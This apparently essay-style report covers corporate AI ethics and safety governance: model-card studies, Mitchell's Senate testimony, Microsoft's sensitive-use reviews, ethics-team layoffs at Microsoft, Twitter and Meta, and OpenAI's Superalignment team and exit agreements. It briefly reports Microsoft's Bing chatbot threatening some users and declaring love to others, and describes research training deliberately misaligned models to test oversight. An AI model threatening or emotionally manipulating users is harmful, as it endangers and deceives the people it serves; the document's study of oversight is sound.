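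Smaller studies found the same gaps but differ on their size. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 378 cards by hand and found many sections missing or empty. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found that cards on Hugging Face held less information than those published by companies or on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and rarely covered ethics. It also found that popular models were no better documented, whereas Liang and colleagues, who studied a much larger collection, found that they were.

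Documentation has probably improved since then, but unevenly. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that over 90% covered evaluation metrics and about 60% named unsuitable uses for the model. The researchers chose the cards to cover many types of model, so the figures may not describe the Hub as a whole. Schoelzel, in *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub*, found that the share of cards with a section on risk, bias or safety rose only from 10% to between 15% and 20% over three years.

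Lack of time only partly explains why models go undocumented. For an experiment in Liang and colleagues' study, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads then rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models. This gives developers a selfish reason to write cards, though more downloads don't show that people used the models more safely. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) checked 500 models and found only a weak link between documentation and performance, so a full card isn't good evidence of a good model either.

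Mitchell wanted to automate as much of the writing of model cards as possible, and *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) pursues that idea with a language model. Automation works well for facts that software already records. By 2022, model-building tools had written about 85% of the environmental impact sections that Liang and colleagues found. It works less well for the section on intended use, because a card is partly meant to make developers think about who might misuse their model, and a developer who accepts a fluent draft may skip that step.

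### Mitchell's statements to the Senate

Mitchell argued for documentation before the US Senate, first in a written statement for a November 2023 forum on "high impact AI". The statement divided people into three groups: those who create or appear in data, those who develop, deploy or use AI, and those whom AI affects whether or not they chose it. It discussed how regulation might apply to each group. She then testified before a subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee in September 2024.

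In the 2024 testimony, Mitchell argued that companies should do due diligence before they develop a system, as well as before they release it, by reviewing earlier research, working out who could be harmed and asking what the public needs. She offered a chart for this that pairs the people involved (users and those affected) with the contexts of use (intended, unintended and out of scope). For the smile detector, a family sorting its photos would be an intended use. A shop scoring how friendly its cashiers looked would be an unintended use, and the cashiers would be affected without having chosen the product.

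This method is easier to apply to a smile detector than to a chatbot, which people use for thousands of purposes. Mitchell answered that "general purpose" is a myth, or a way to avoid saying which tasks a system is for. Developers can test the most likely tasks in advance, but even a long list will omit some that users invent later.

Mitchell also said that companies have no standard practice for measuring what is in their training data, and that no mature science explains how that data shapes a model's behaviour. She asked Congress to fund this research and to require documentation. She suggested that the law could specify what companies must show, such as fair performance across protected groups, and let them decide how to achieve it. Where documents contain trade secrets or private data, approved outsiders could inspect them under a confidentiality agreement.

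She told the senators that, as far as she could tell, existing protections for employees who speak out were "virtually meaningless", because a company can easily retaliate against a whistleblower and claim another reason, especially under at-will employment. She proposed a government-supported body to which technology workers could report harmful practices, much as financial whistleblowers can report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

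She also told them that Hugging Face was where, "for the first time, I was permitted to study" how AI development connected to policy. This is evidence of real freedom, and it reflects poorly on her earlier employers. But Hugging Face has its own interests in policy. It lists her 2023 statement in its *Policy Materials* beside those of its chief executive, Clément Delangue, under an introduction that promotes "responsible openness". Her statement may have been useful to the company even if she wrote exactly what she thought.

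### Senior ethics posts at Salesforce and IBM

At Salesforce and IBM, senior ethics posts are closer to management. Paula Goldman became Salesforce's first chief ethical and humane use officer in 2019. Her office works on rules for how customers may use the company's software. That year, Salesforce barred retailers from using its software to sell semi-automatic weapons to civilians, a rule that could drive away customers.

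IBM has an AI Ethics Board with members from across the company, which reviews proposed products and policies and can make decisions about them. In 2023 its leaders were Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy and trust officer, and Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist who was IBM's global leader for AI ethics. The board gave Montgomery a way to influence products that Mitchell's job description lacks, though she shared it with business executives. At all three companies, the ethics staff ultimately report to a chief executive who can overrule them.

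Mitchell also has more freedom than a corporate ethics officer, who speaks for the company and has to defend its decisions. As a researcher, she can publish, write code and criticise the industry under her own name.

### Whether an open platform gives more freedom

The case for the open platform is that Mitchell needs little permission to do her work. She can inspect models and datasets that are already public, and outsiders can check her findings. At Google, her team studied technology that the company's main products depended on. Hugging Face depends much less on any single model, so a paper on one model's faults threatens little of its income.

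For the same reason, her freedom to criticise such models has done the company little harm. Criticism of closed models from Google or OpenAI may even help a business that promotes open ones. Research showing that a popular kind of open model does more harm than good would test that freedom more, because the remedy might be to remove models that attract users to the Hub. In a 2023 interview with TIME, Mitchell doubted that bad actors using open models cause net harm, since they still need social media or other services to reach many people. That argument is stronger for propaganda than for software that helps someone break into computers. It also happens to suit her employer's interests, as Google's defence of large language models suited Google's.

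A smaller conflict already exists over model cards. Hugging Face could refuse to list any model without a section on limitations, which would improve documentation more than another template would. The rule would also annoy the volunteers who upload most of the models and might send them to a rival site. No public evidence shows that Mitchell has asked for such a rule or that the company has refused one, and according to her published job description, she could only recommend it.

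## Microsoft, Twitter and Meta: which teams survived the layoffs of 2022 and 2023

Technology companies cut hundreds of thousands of jobs in late 2022 and 2023 and disbanded several well-known ethics teams. Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team but kept its Office of Responsible AI. Ethics and Society could only give advice, while the Office of Responsible AI ran a review that some products had to go through before release.

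### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Ethics and Society belonged to Microsoft's AI division and helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. The team peaked at about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which broke the news of the team's closure. A former member said colleagues would read the principles from the Office of Responsible AI and not know how to use them. One of the team's tools was Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers wrote imaginary reviews of a product from the viewpoint of people it might affect.

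In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting where John Montgomery, the vice president in charge, explained the decision. He said staff were under "very very high" pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers fast. By March 2023 Microsoft had invested $11 billion in OpenAI, and it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

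One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider because the company's negative effects on society were significant. He refused, saying that the pressures would remain the same. But he said that the team was "evolving" and would not go away, and that product teams would take over more of its work. About five months later, on 6 March 2023, the remaining members learned on a video call with him that Microsoft was closing the team.

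The team had spent its last year identifying the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products. In a memo about Bing Image Creator, which generates images from text, it warned that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as "painting", produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team proposed blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for their name. Employees say Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a few countries in October 2022. Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts may be true, since Microsoft could have made other changes and the team had no power to require the ones it had proposed.

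Fortune's *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (2023) said the closure was easy to see as the removal of "bothersome friction" during a race with competitors. The recording supports this reading of the October cut, because Montgomery gave the pressure to ship as his reason. It is weaker evidence about the March closure, which was part of a round of 10,000 layoffs, or roughly 5% of Microsoft's workforce, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team while going all out on ChatGPT*. Microsoft's explanation was that it had spent six years adding people who did this work to its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI.

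### The Office of Responsible AI and its written standard

Microsoft set up the Office of Responsible AI in 2019. Natasha Crampton, a lawyer, heads it as chief responsible AI officer. The office is part of the legal and corporate affairs department under Brad Smith, the company's president, so it is separate from the division that was rushing to ship OpenAI's models.

The office's authority comes from the Responsible AI Standard, a set of internal rules for building AI systems. The June 2022 version (Microsoft, 2022) required every team to complete an impact assessment early and to secure all required approvals before development began. The team had to update the assessment at least once a year and before each new stage of release. It also had to report any sensitive use to the office and follow any extra requirements from the review, whereas Ethics and Society never had such a rule to back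 its advice.

The Standard was less strict about what happened when a system fell short. Teams set their own release criteria, such as a minimum level of performance for every demographic group and a maximum gap between groups. If a system missed its criteria for human oversight, the team could still release it, but had to agree with its reviewers on a plan for managing the problem until someone could fix it.

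Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard, with more than 80 employees from over 30 teams taking part. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the new version has core requirements for all AI models, platforms and applications, and additional ones for particular situations. For example, developers of chatbots that remember their users between conversations have to limit how far the chatbot imitates a person and help users avoid becoming emotionally entangled with it, with stronger safeguards for young people.

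### How a sensitive use goes through review

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, an undated training page, describes how one request went through the sensitive-use review. A law enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside.

An employee entered the three uses into a central reporting tool, which sends each case to a "Responsible AI Champ", a colleague who promotes the rules in that part of the business. The Champ, the Office of Responsible AI and the team dealing with the customer gathered the facts, assessed how the system might affect people and looked for a precedent. Cases without a precedent go to a group of specialists, which here was a working group of Aether, Microsoft's internal advisory committee on AI ethics. Microsoft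 describes a Sensitive Uses Panel in its first transparency report, from May 2024. The panel includes experts in human rights, social science, privacy and security, and takes the cases with the greatest potential impact. According to the training page, senior executives decide cases that are both new and high-impact.

The working group refused to support using the technology in traffic stops. It judged the technology too immature for a setting where a mistake could lead to a wrongful arrest and mistakes were more likely for women and minorities. The customer dropped the idea. The group did allow a trial inside the prison, provided that people stayed in control of the system and that the customer trained its staff and came back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else.

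Smith has described a very similar refusal. A California agency wanted to run a face scan whenever its officers pulled anyone over, and Microsoft told it that "this technology is not your answer", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns*. This is probably the same request, in which case Microsoft has described one refusal more than once.

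Most reviews seem to end with conditions. Microsoft restricted which customers could use Custom Neural Voice, which can produce a near-perfect copy of someone's voice, because of a review. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes another review, of Smart Impression, which drafts the summary of a radiologist's report. The reviewers worried that it would mention findings that weren't in the report or omit a finding's location in the body. To meet their requirements, the developers turned the feature off by default and required the radiologist to approve each draft before it entered a patient's record. By the end of a public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with minor edits or none. The rest needed more work or went unused, which suggests that the approval step was useful.

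More recent cases involve AI agents. Copilot Cowork, which Microsoft released widely in June 2026, can send emails and arrange meetings on a user's behalf. It has to ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission, and its developers set it to refuse requests to assess an individual employee's performance. Reviewers of Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, were concerned that people leave out important details. For example, someone with a sore calf may not mention a recent long flight, even though long flights raise the risk of a blood clot. The developers made the system ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped test it.

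Microsoft says it received 300 sensitive-use submissions in 2023 and more than 900 between 2019 and the end of that year. By June 2026 the total had passed 1,900, and nearly two new cases were arriving each working day. Nearly 30% of the cases from the latest twelve months involved systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those systems were in healthcare and life sciences. Ordinary reviews of generative AI products rose faster, nearly doubling from about 1,300 in 2024.

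These totals do not separate approvals from refusals. Microsoft says it has sometimes advised teams not to proceed, but Smart Impression, Copilot Cowork and Copilot Health all went ahead. A review before release also does not guarantee a good product. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, when the Standard was already in force, and within days had to limit the length of conversations because the chatbot was threatening some users and telling others that it loved them.

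### Twitter's machine-learning ethics team

Twitter's ethics team published audits of its employer's own algorithms, which few companies allow. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who had founded an algorithm-auditing company, led the team from early 2021. Its best-known audit was of the software that cropped photographs for previews, which users had said favoured white faces. Researchers gave the software pairs of faces from different groups and recorded which one it selected. Its selections differed from equal treatment by 8% in favour of women over men and by 4% in favour of white people over Black people. Twitter largely stopped cropping photographs automatically, and Chowdhury wrote that people should decide for themselves how to crop them.

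That August the team offered outsiders prizes for finding more faults in the cropping software. The winner showed that the software favoured faces that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned.

In October 2021 Twitter published a more awkward study, in which Ferenc Huszár, Luca Belli and colleagues examined how its ranked timeline treated politicians. The company had kept a random group of users on a plain chronological timeline since 2016, so the researchers could measure what ranking added. Ranking boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they studied, and they did not know why.

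Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half of its roughly 7,500 employees on 4 November. All but one member of the ethics team lost their jobs, according to CNBC. Musk wrote that Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day and that he had no choice. Those financial losses do not explain how the company chose which jobs to cut.

The layoffs were much lighter in trust and safety, the department that removes abuse and illegal material. Yoel Roth, who ran it, said that the layoffs took about 15% of his staff and affected front-line moderators the least. But according to figures the company later gave Australia's online safety regulator, by May 2023 it had cut trust and safety staff by 30% worldwide, and the engineers among them from 279 to 55.

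### Meta's Responsible AI team and its risk reviews

Meta's Responsible AI team built Fairness Flow, a tool that checks whether a model makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. But MIT Technology Review reported in March 2021 that fairness testing was still largely optional at the company, then called Facebook. The teams behind the news feed and advertising did not have to do it.

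In September 2022 Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who had looked for possible harms in new products. Layoffs in 2023 shrank its separate Responsible AI team. Business Insider reported that this team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments over its proposals. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta was dispersing the remaining members. Most moved to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. A Meta spokesman said the company would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and that these employees would continue to support such work across the company.

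Most of the remaining staff kept their jobs, so "dispersed" is fairer than "cut". An ethicist who works alongside the engineers may hear about a problem earlier, as Google argued when it moved its own responsible-AI teams, but she also has a manager whose job is to ship the product. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a pattern at several companies, including Meta, Google and Twitter, in which executives lose interest in such a team, gradually reduce its funding, dissolve it in a reorganisation, and announce that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

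An agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission also required Meta to assess new products for privacy risks, and for years most changes needed approval from human assessors. In May 2025 NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an instant decision listing the risks and requirements. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements.

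Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. But the documents showed it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in the department that ran the reviews and told staff it needed fewer people there because the process was now more automated.

Automating simple reviews can be sensible. Microsoft also uses a questionnaire to sort products by risk, and an assessor who spends all day on trivial changes has less time for dangerous ones. But the team launching the product answers the questions. It won't report a risk it hasn't noticed, and if it is in a hurry, it has a reason to describe its product as routine.

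### Were ethics staff the target?

One explanation of who survived is that companies cut ethics staff in particular, because they slow down launches and bring unwelcome news. Another is that companies cut any team that a product could be released without, whatever its subject. The explanations make different predictions about different kinds of team:

| Kind of team | If ethics staff were the target | If a required step protected teams |
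|---|---|---|
| Ethics team with a required step | Heavy cuts | Light cuts |
| Ethics team that only advises | Heavy cuts | Heavy cuts |
| Other team that only advises | Average cuts | Heavy cuts |
| Other team with a required step | Average cuts | Light cuts |

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, Twitter's ethics team and Meta's Responsible AI team all seem to belong in the second row, where the predictions are the same, so more closures of this kind would not help determine which explanation is right. Cases in the first and third rows are more informative.

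The Office of Responsible AI, which belongs in the first row, survived. Microsoft reports that its wider responsible AI community grew from 350 to over 400 people in the second half of 2023, though only about a third of its members worked on this full time that spring. Twitter's layoffs gutted two teams that belong in the third row, the communications department and the editors who curated news on the site. Neither had to approve a release. These cases favour the explanation based on required steps.

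The evidence is thin, though. If Microsoft had made all its cuts by closing whole teams of equal size, it would have closed one team in twenty, so the closure of one small team isn't surprising. The Office of Responsible AI might also have survived the layoffs without any required step, because it was part of the legal department, had the support of the company's president, and kept getting more work from new AI laws.

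Requiring a review may also do more to preserve the review than to protect the jobs of the people who carry it out. Meta still reviews its products for risk, but with fewer people. Twitter, too, had an agreement with the FTC that required privacy reviews. When its chief privacy officer and other senior compliance staff resigned in November 2022, a company lawyer warned colleagues that engineers would have to certify their own compliance with the rules.

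To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know the subject, reporting line and power over releases of each central team at several companies before the layoffs, and its size then and a year later. They could then compare advisory ethics teams with other advisory teams under the same executives, such as those for accessibility or user research. If the ethics teams shrank more, they were probably a target. Records of how managers chose which teams to cut would be more direct evidence, and courts can sometimes obtain them in lawsuits over dismissals. OpenAI's later closures of safety teams provide more cases, and interviews with ethics staff can suggest motives, but neither can replace this comparison.

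Microsoft could help by publishing how many of its 1,900 sensitive-use cases ended in a refusal or a long delay. A low number could mean that the company kept the office partly because it rarely stopped or delayed work. It could also mean that employees had learned which ideas would fail and stopped submitting them, so Microsoft would need to explain the figure too.

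## OpenAI, 2023 to 2024: the Superalignment team and the exit agreements

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 and pledged a fifth of the computing power it had at the time to the team's work. Ten months later both of its leaders resigned and OpenAI closed the team. In the same week the news site Vox revealed that departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they agreed never to criticise the company. Money played a larger part than it had at Google, because the researchers needed expensive chips for their work and many of them stood to lose large sums if they criticised OpenAI after leaving.

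### The team and the 20% pledge

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike gave a new team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence. This means getting an AI that is much more capable than any person to do what people intend. Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Leike, who ran OpenAI's alignment research.

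They worried that the usual training method depends on human judgement. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This stops working when the answers are too difficult for anyone to judge, as a million lines of computer code might be.

Sutskever and Leike planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and to run it on a huge scale. To trust it, the team would need AI tools that help people check another AI's work, and automated searches for bad behaviour and its causes inside the model. The team would also train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its tests caught them.

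OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reports that Leike called this "not a small amount" on Twitter. He later described the team to The New Yorker as "a pretty effective retention tool", because it gave people who worried about superintelligence a reason to stay.

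### How much computing power the team received

In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work who said the team never received anything close to the promised computing power. OpenAI divided its chips among its teams every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between those allocations. By these accounts, executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI answered Fortune's questions.

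Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that the Superalignment team got between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the relevant passages in *OpenAI #16*.

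It is harder than it looks to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the company never defined it. One of Kahn's sources said that the team didn't know how OpenAI would spread the 20% over the four years. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the team might have expected any of these amounts:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
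| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20% in equal parts | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20%, mostly at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

If the company also used 100 units in the team's first year, a share of 1% to 2% is 1 or 2 units. This is far below 20 and well below 5, but close to what the last row allows. OpenAI could therefore argue that it still had three years to catch up when it closed the team. Murati's reported remark makes that hard to believe, since a company doesn't normally plan to deliver in the fourth year something its chief technology officer considers unrealistic.

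In July 2024, Senator Schatz of Hawaii and four colleagues asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its computing power went to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that OpenAI would continue to allocate 20% to "safety-related research" over several years, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the commitment covered safety work across the company.

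The 2023 announcement partly supports this, because it pledged the computing power to a problem and said that many teams would contribute. But it also described the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT as separate work. If OpenAI counts tests of its current products towards the 20%, it can keep the promise without giving the original problem much more computing power than it received.

### Why chips decide what a safety team can study

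The team's best-known paper, from December 2023, shows what the researchers needed the chips for. They wanted to know whether people could supervise an AI more capable than themselves, so as a stand-in they tested whether a weak model could supervise a strong one. A model about as capable as GPT-2, from 2019, labelled the answers to a range of language tasks. The researchers then trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included, while encouraging it to keep its own answer when it confidently disagreed with the label. GPT-4 then performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was better than the weaker model but still well below its own best.

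This experiment required training OpenAI's largest model repeatedly. A team with only a few old chips could have tried the method on small models, but it would have had to guess whether the result held for the large models the research was meant for. Training a misaligned model to test the safety checks takes a lot of computing power for the same reason. According to Kahn, the shortage blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

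An executive can turn down a request for chips without objecting to the research or even reading it. Unlike Google's order to Timnit Gebru, a refusal at a quarterly budget meeting looks like ordinary management to outsiders.

Denying chips to a safety team is often ordinary management. OpenAI was also short of chips for its paying customers, and in November 2023 it stopped accepting new ChatGPT Plus subscribers because it could not meet demand. Product revenue also helps pay for the chips that safety researchers use. But OpenAI knew about these competing demands when it promised computing power to the Superalignment team, and it could have promised less.

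### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team, lost his job in April 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed him and a colleague for allegedly leaking information.

Aschenbrenner gave his version that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI was badly protected against foreign governments stealing its secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent it to some members of the board, and human resources gave him a formal warning for it. The alleged leak was a document about future safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing what he thought was sensitive. He said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, and told him that if not for the memo, it would have warned him again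 instead of firing him.

OpenAI told reporters that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

Both sides agree that he gave an internal document to outsiders, which most companies forbid. They disagree about whether it contained real secrets and whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone else for sharing it. His account of what the company told him would, if accurate, settle the second question, but only he has described that conversation in public. No one outside the company judged whether it was enforcing a rule or punishing a critic, which was also the case when Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell.

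### The resignations of May 2024

The Superalignment team had also lost its most powerful supporter, Sutskever. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, and Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever never came back to work, and Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share of the chips. Five of them said the shortage grew worse afterward. One said it had been just as bad from the start, which would make it less likely that executives were punishing the team for Sutskever's vote.

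Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned within a day. On 17 May Leike explained his resignation on X. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, and wanted the company to put far more effort into security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He ended by telling OpenAI's employees that he believed they could change the culture and was counting on them (Goldman, 2024).

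Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep pace with the stakes of each new model. They wanted close feedback between testing and development, and argued that experience with real systems would show how to proceed. This is a serious position that many researchers share, but it did not answer Leike's main complaint, because his team was already experimenting on real systems and had asked for the chips to do more.

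OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. It said it was moving them into its wider research division so that they would no longer work separately. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this argument seriously but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Google and Meta had defended similar moves in similar terms. At OpenAI, the move also left the researchers without a team leader to request chips for them.

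Leike moved to Anthropic, a competitor, before the end of May, and many of the researchers soon left OpenAI too. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August, including John Schulman, a cofounder who had taken over the alignment work after Leike. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that about half of the people working on the long-term risks of AI had left.

Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that other teams were continuing some of the Superalignment team's research, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026).

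### How the exit agreements worked

On the same day as Leike's posts, Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, explained in Vox why so few former employees had talked about OpenAI. She had obtained the agreement that the company asked them to sign when they left. In a second article, on 22 May, Vox published more of the documents. They show how the arrangement worked:

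1. While working at OpenAI, employees earned units of equity in the company, often worth more than their salaries. The units vested, or became theirs, on a fixed schedule. In most technology companies an employee keeps vested equity whatever happens later.
2. On leaving, employees received a letter telling them to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. In two cases that Vox examined, the paperwork itself expired after seven days.
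3. The agreement that came with the release included a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. They also could not admit that the clause existed.
4. In return, they received only the equity that they had already earned.
5. Those who refused faced the loss of that equity. When one of them hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him that he would not be able to sell them.

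The threat in the last step was nearly as serious as cancellation. Because OpenAI was private, its employees could usually sell their equity only when the company arranged a sale, known as a tender offer. A person excluded from every tender offer might never be able to sell their units. OpenAI's incorporation documents gave the company complete discretion over who took part, and also allowed it to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed.

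An invented case shows the choice departing employees faced. Martin leaves OpenAI after three years with $80,000 in savings and vested units worth $1.5 million at the last tender offer price. He wants to write an article arguing that the company tests its models too hastily. He receives the exit documents and has seven days to sign them.

If Martin signs, he keeps the units but abandons the article, and he can't tell anyone why. If he refuses, he thinks there is an 80% chance that OpenAI will do nothing, a 10% chance that it will cancel the units and a 10% chance that it will stop him from selling them. If units he can't sell are counted as worthless, refusing costs him $300,000 on average, nearly four times his savings, for an article that will earn him little. He would like to know whether OpenAI has ever carried out the threat, but most of the former employees who could tell him have signed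 and can't discuss it. The threat can therefore silence him even if the company never intends to act on it.

Kokotajlo faced this choice in April 2024 and refused to sign. The New York Times reported that he was prepared to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his net worth.

### What OpenAI withdrew

Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Kwon told staff that it had been in the documents since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

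The signatures Vox found make these explanations less convincing. Altman signed the incorporation documents in April 2023. This doesn't prove he knew about the provision, because chief executives sign long legal documents that they have not read closely. Kwon's case is more awkward, since he signed the letter telling departing employees in plain language to sign or lose their units. In emails that spring, OpenAI representatives also told people who were leaving that refusing could affect their equity and that this was "true for everyone".

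On 23 May the company told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles (2024). OpenAI also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit documents and released former employees from existing ones, except where OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the release covered a majority of past employees.

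OpenAI did not at first promise to let everyone sell their equity. A spokesperson told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked. In June CNBC reported that the company had changed its policy to treat current and former employees equally in tender offers. The release still left some people unsure what they could say. One former employee asked human resources for permission before mentioning that the agreement had existed, because the promise to keep it secret still seemed to apply.

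OpenAI gave up most of this within a week, without a court order or new law. Bad publicity probably worked so quickly because the company depended on researchers who could easily work elsewhere and who all had vested equity or hoped to.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to let their staff speak openly about risks. They argued that employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account while governments do not oversee them effectively. Ordinary protections for whistleblowers mostly cover reports of illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not illegal. The letter had four requests:

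- Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
- Current and former employees should have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- Companies should support open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
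- Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. The four current OpenAI employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

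OpenAI replied that its employees already had an anonymous hotline and could go to its Safety and Security Committee, but neither was the independent organisation the signatories had asked for. OpenAI had announced the committee a week earlier, and VentureBeat noted that it included many of OpenAI's board members.

Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, objected more strongly. He supported protection for whistleblowers in general but thought the last request would in effect let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they saw fit. Confidential information from a leading AI company can be dangerous in the wrong hands. He also warned that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they expected those staff to go public after losing an argument.

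Achiam's description of the letter is somewhat unfair, because the signatories accepted that staff should first use an anonymous internal and regulatory process, once an adequate one existed. But they did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed, so in practice the employee would decide. An independent body with the power to receive secrets would answer much of his objection, because an employee could then report a risk without publishing it. His point about meetings is harder to answer, because a reviewer depends on what colleagues tell her, and any right to go over their heads gives them a reason to tell her less.

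### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US investment regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing such reports.

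This accusation was more serious than Vox's because a company can often ask a former employee not to disparage it in public, but it can't lawfully stop her from reporting a crime to a regulator. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Such a policy doesn't help much if the employee has signed a contract that appears to forbid those reports. The SEC usually keeps its inquiries confidential, and the complaint alone does not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

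The Post also reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. The five senators wrote their letter of 22 July in response to the reports about testing, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). Senator Chuck Grassley wrote separately that he feared the agreements were stifling legally protected reports. In his answer to the five senators, Kwon repeated that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement terms unless they were mutual. Legislators have since passed laws to protect AI employees who report certain risks.

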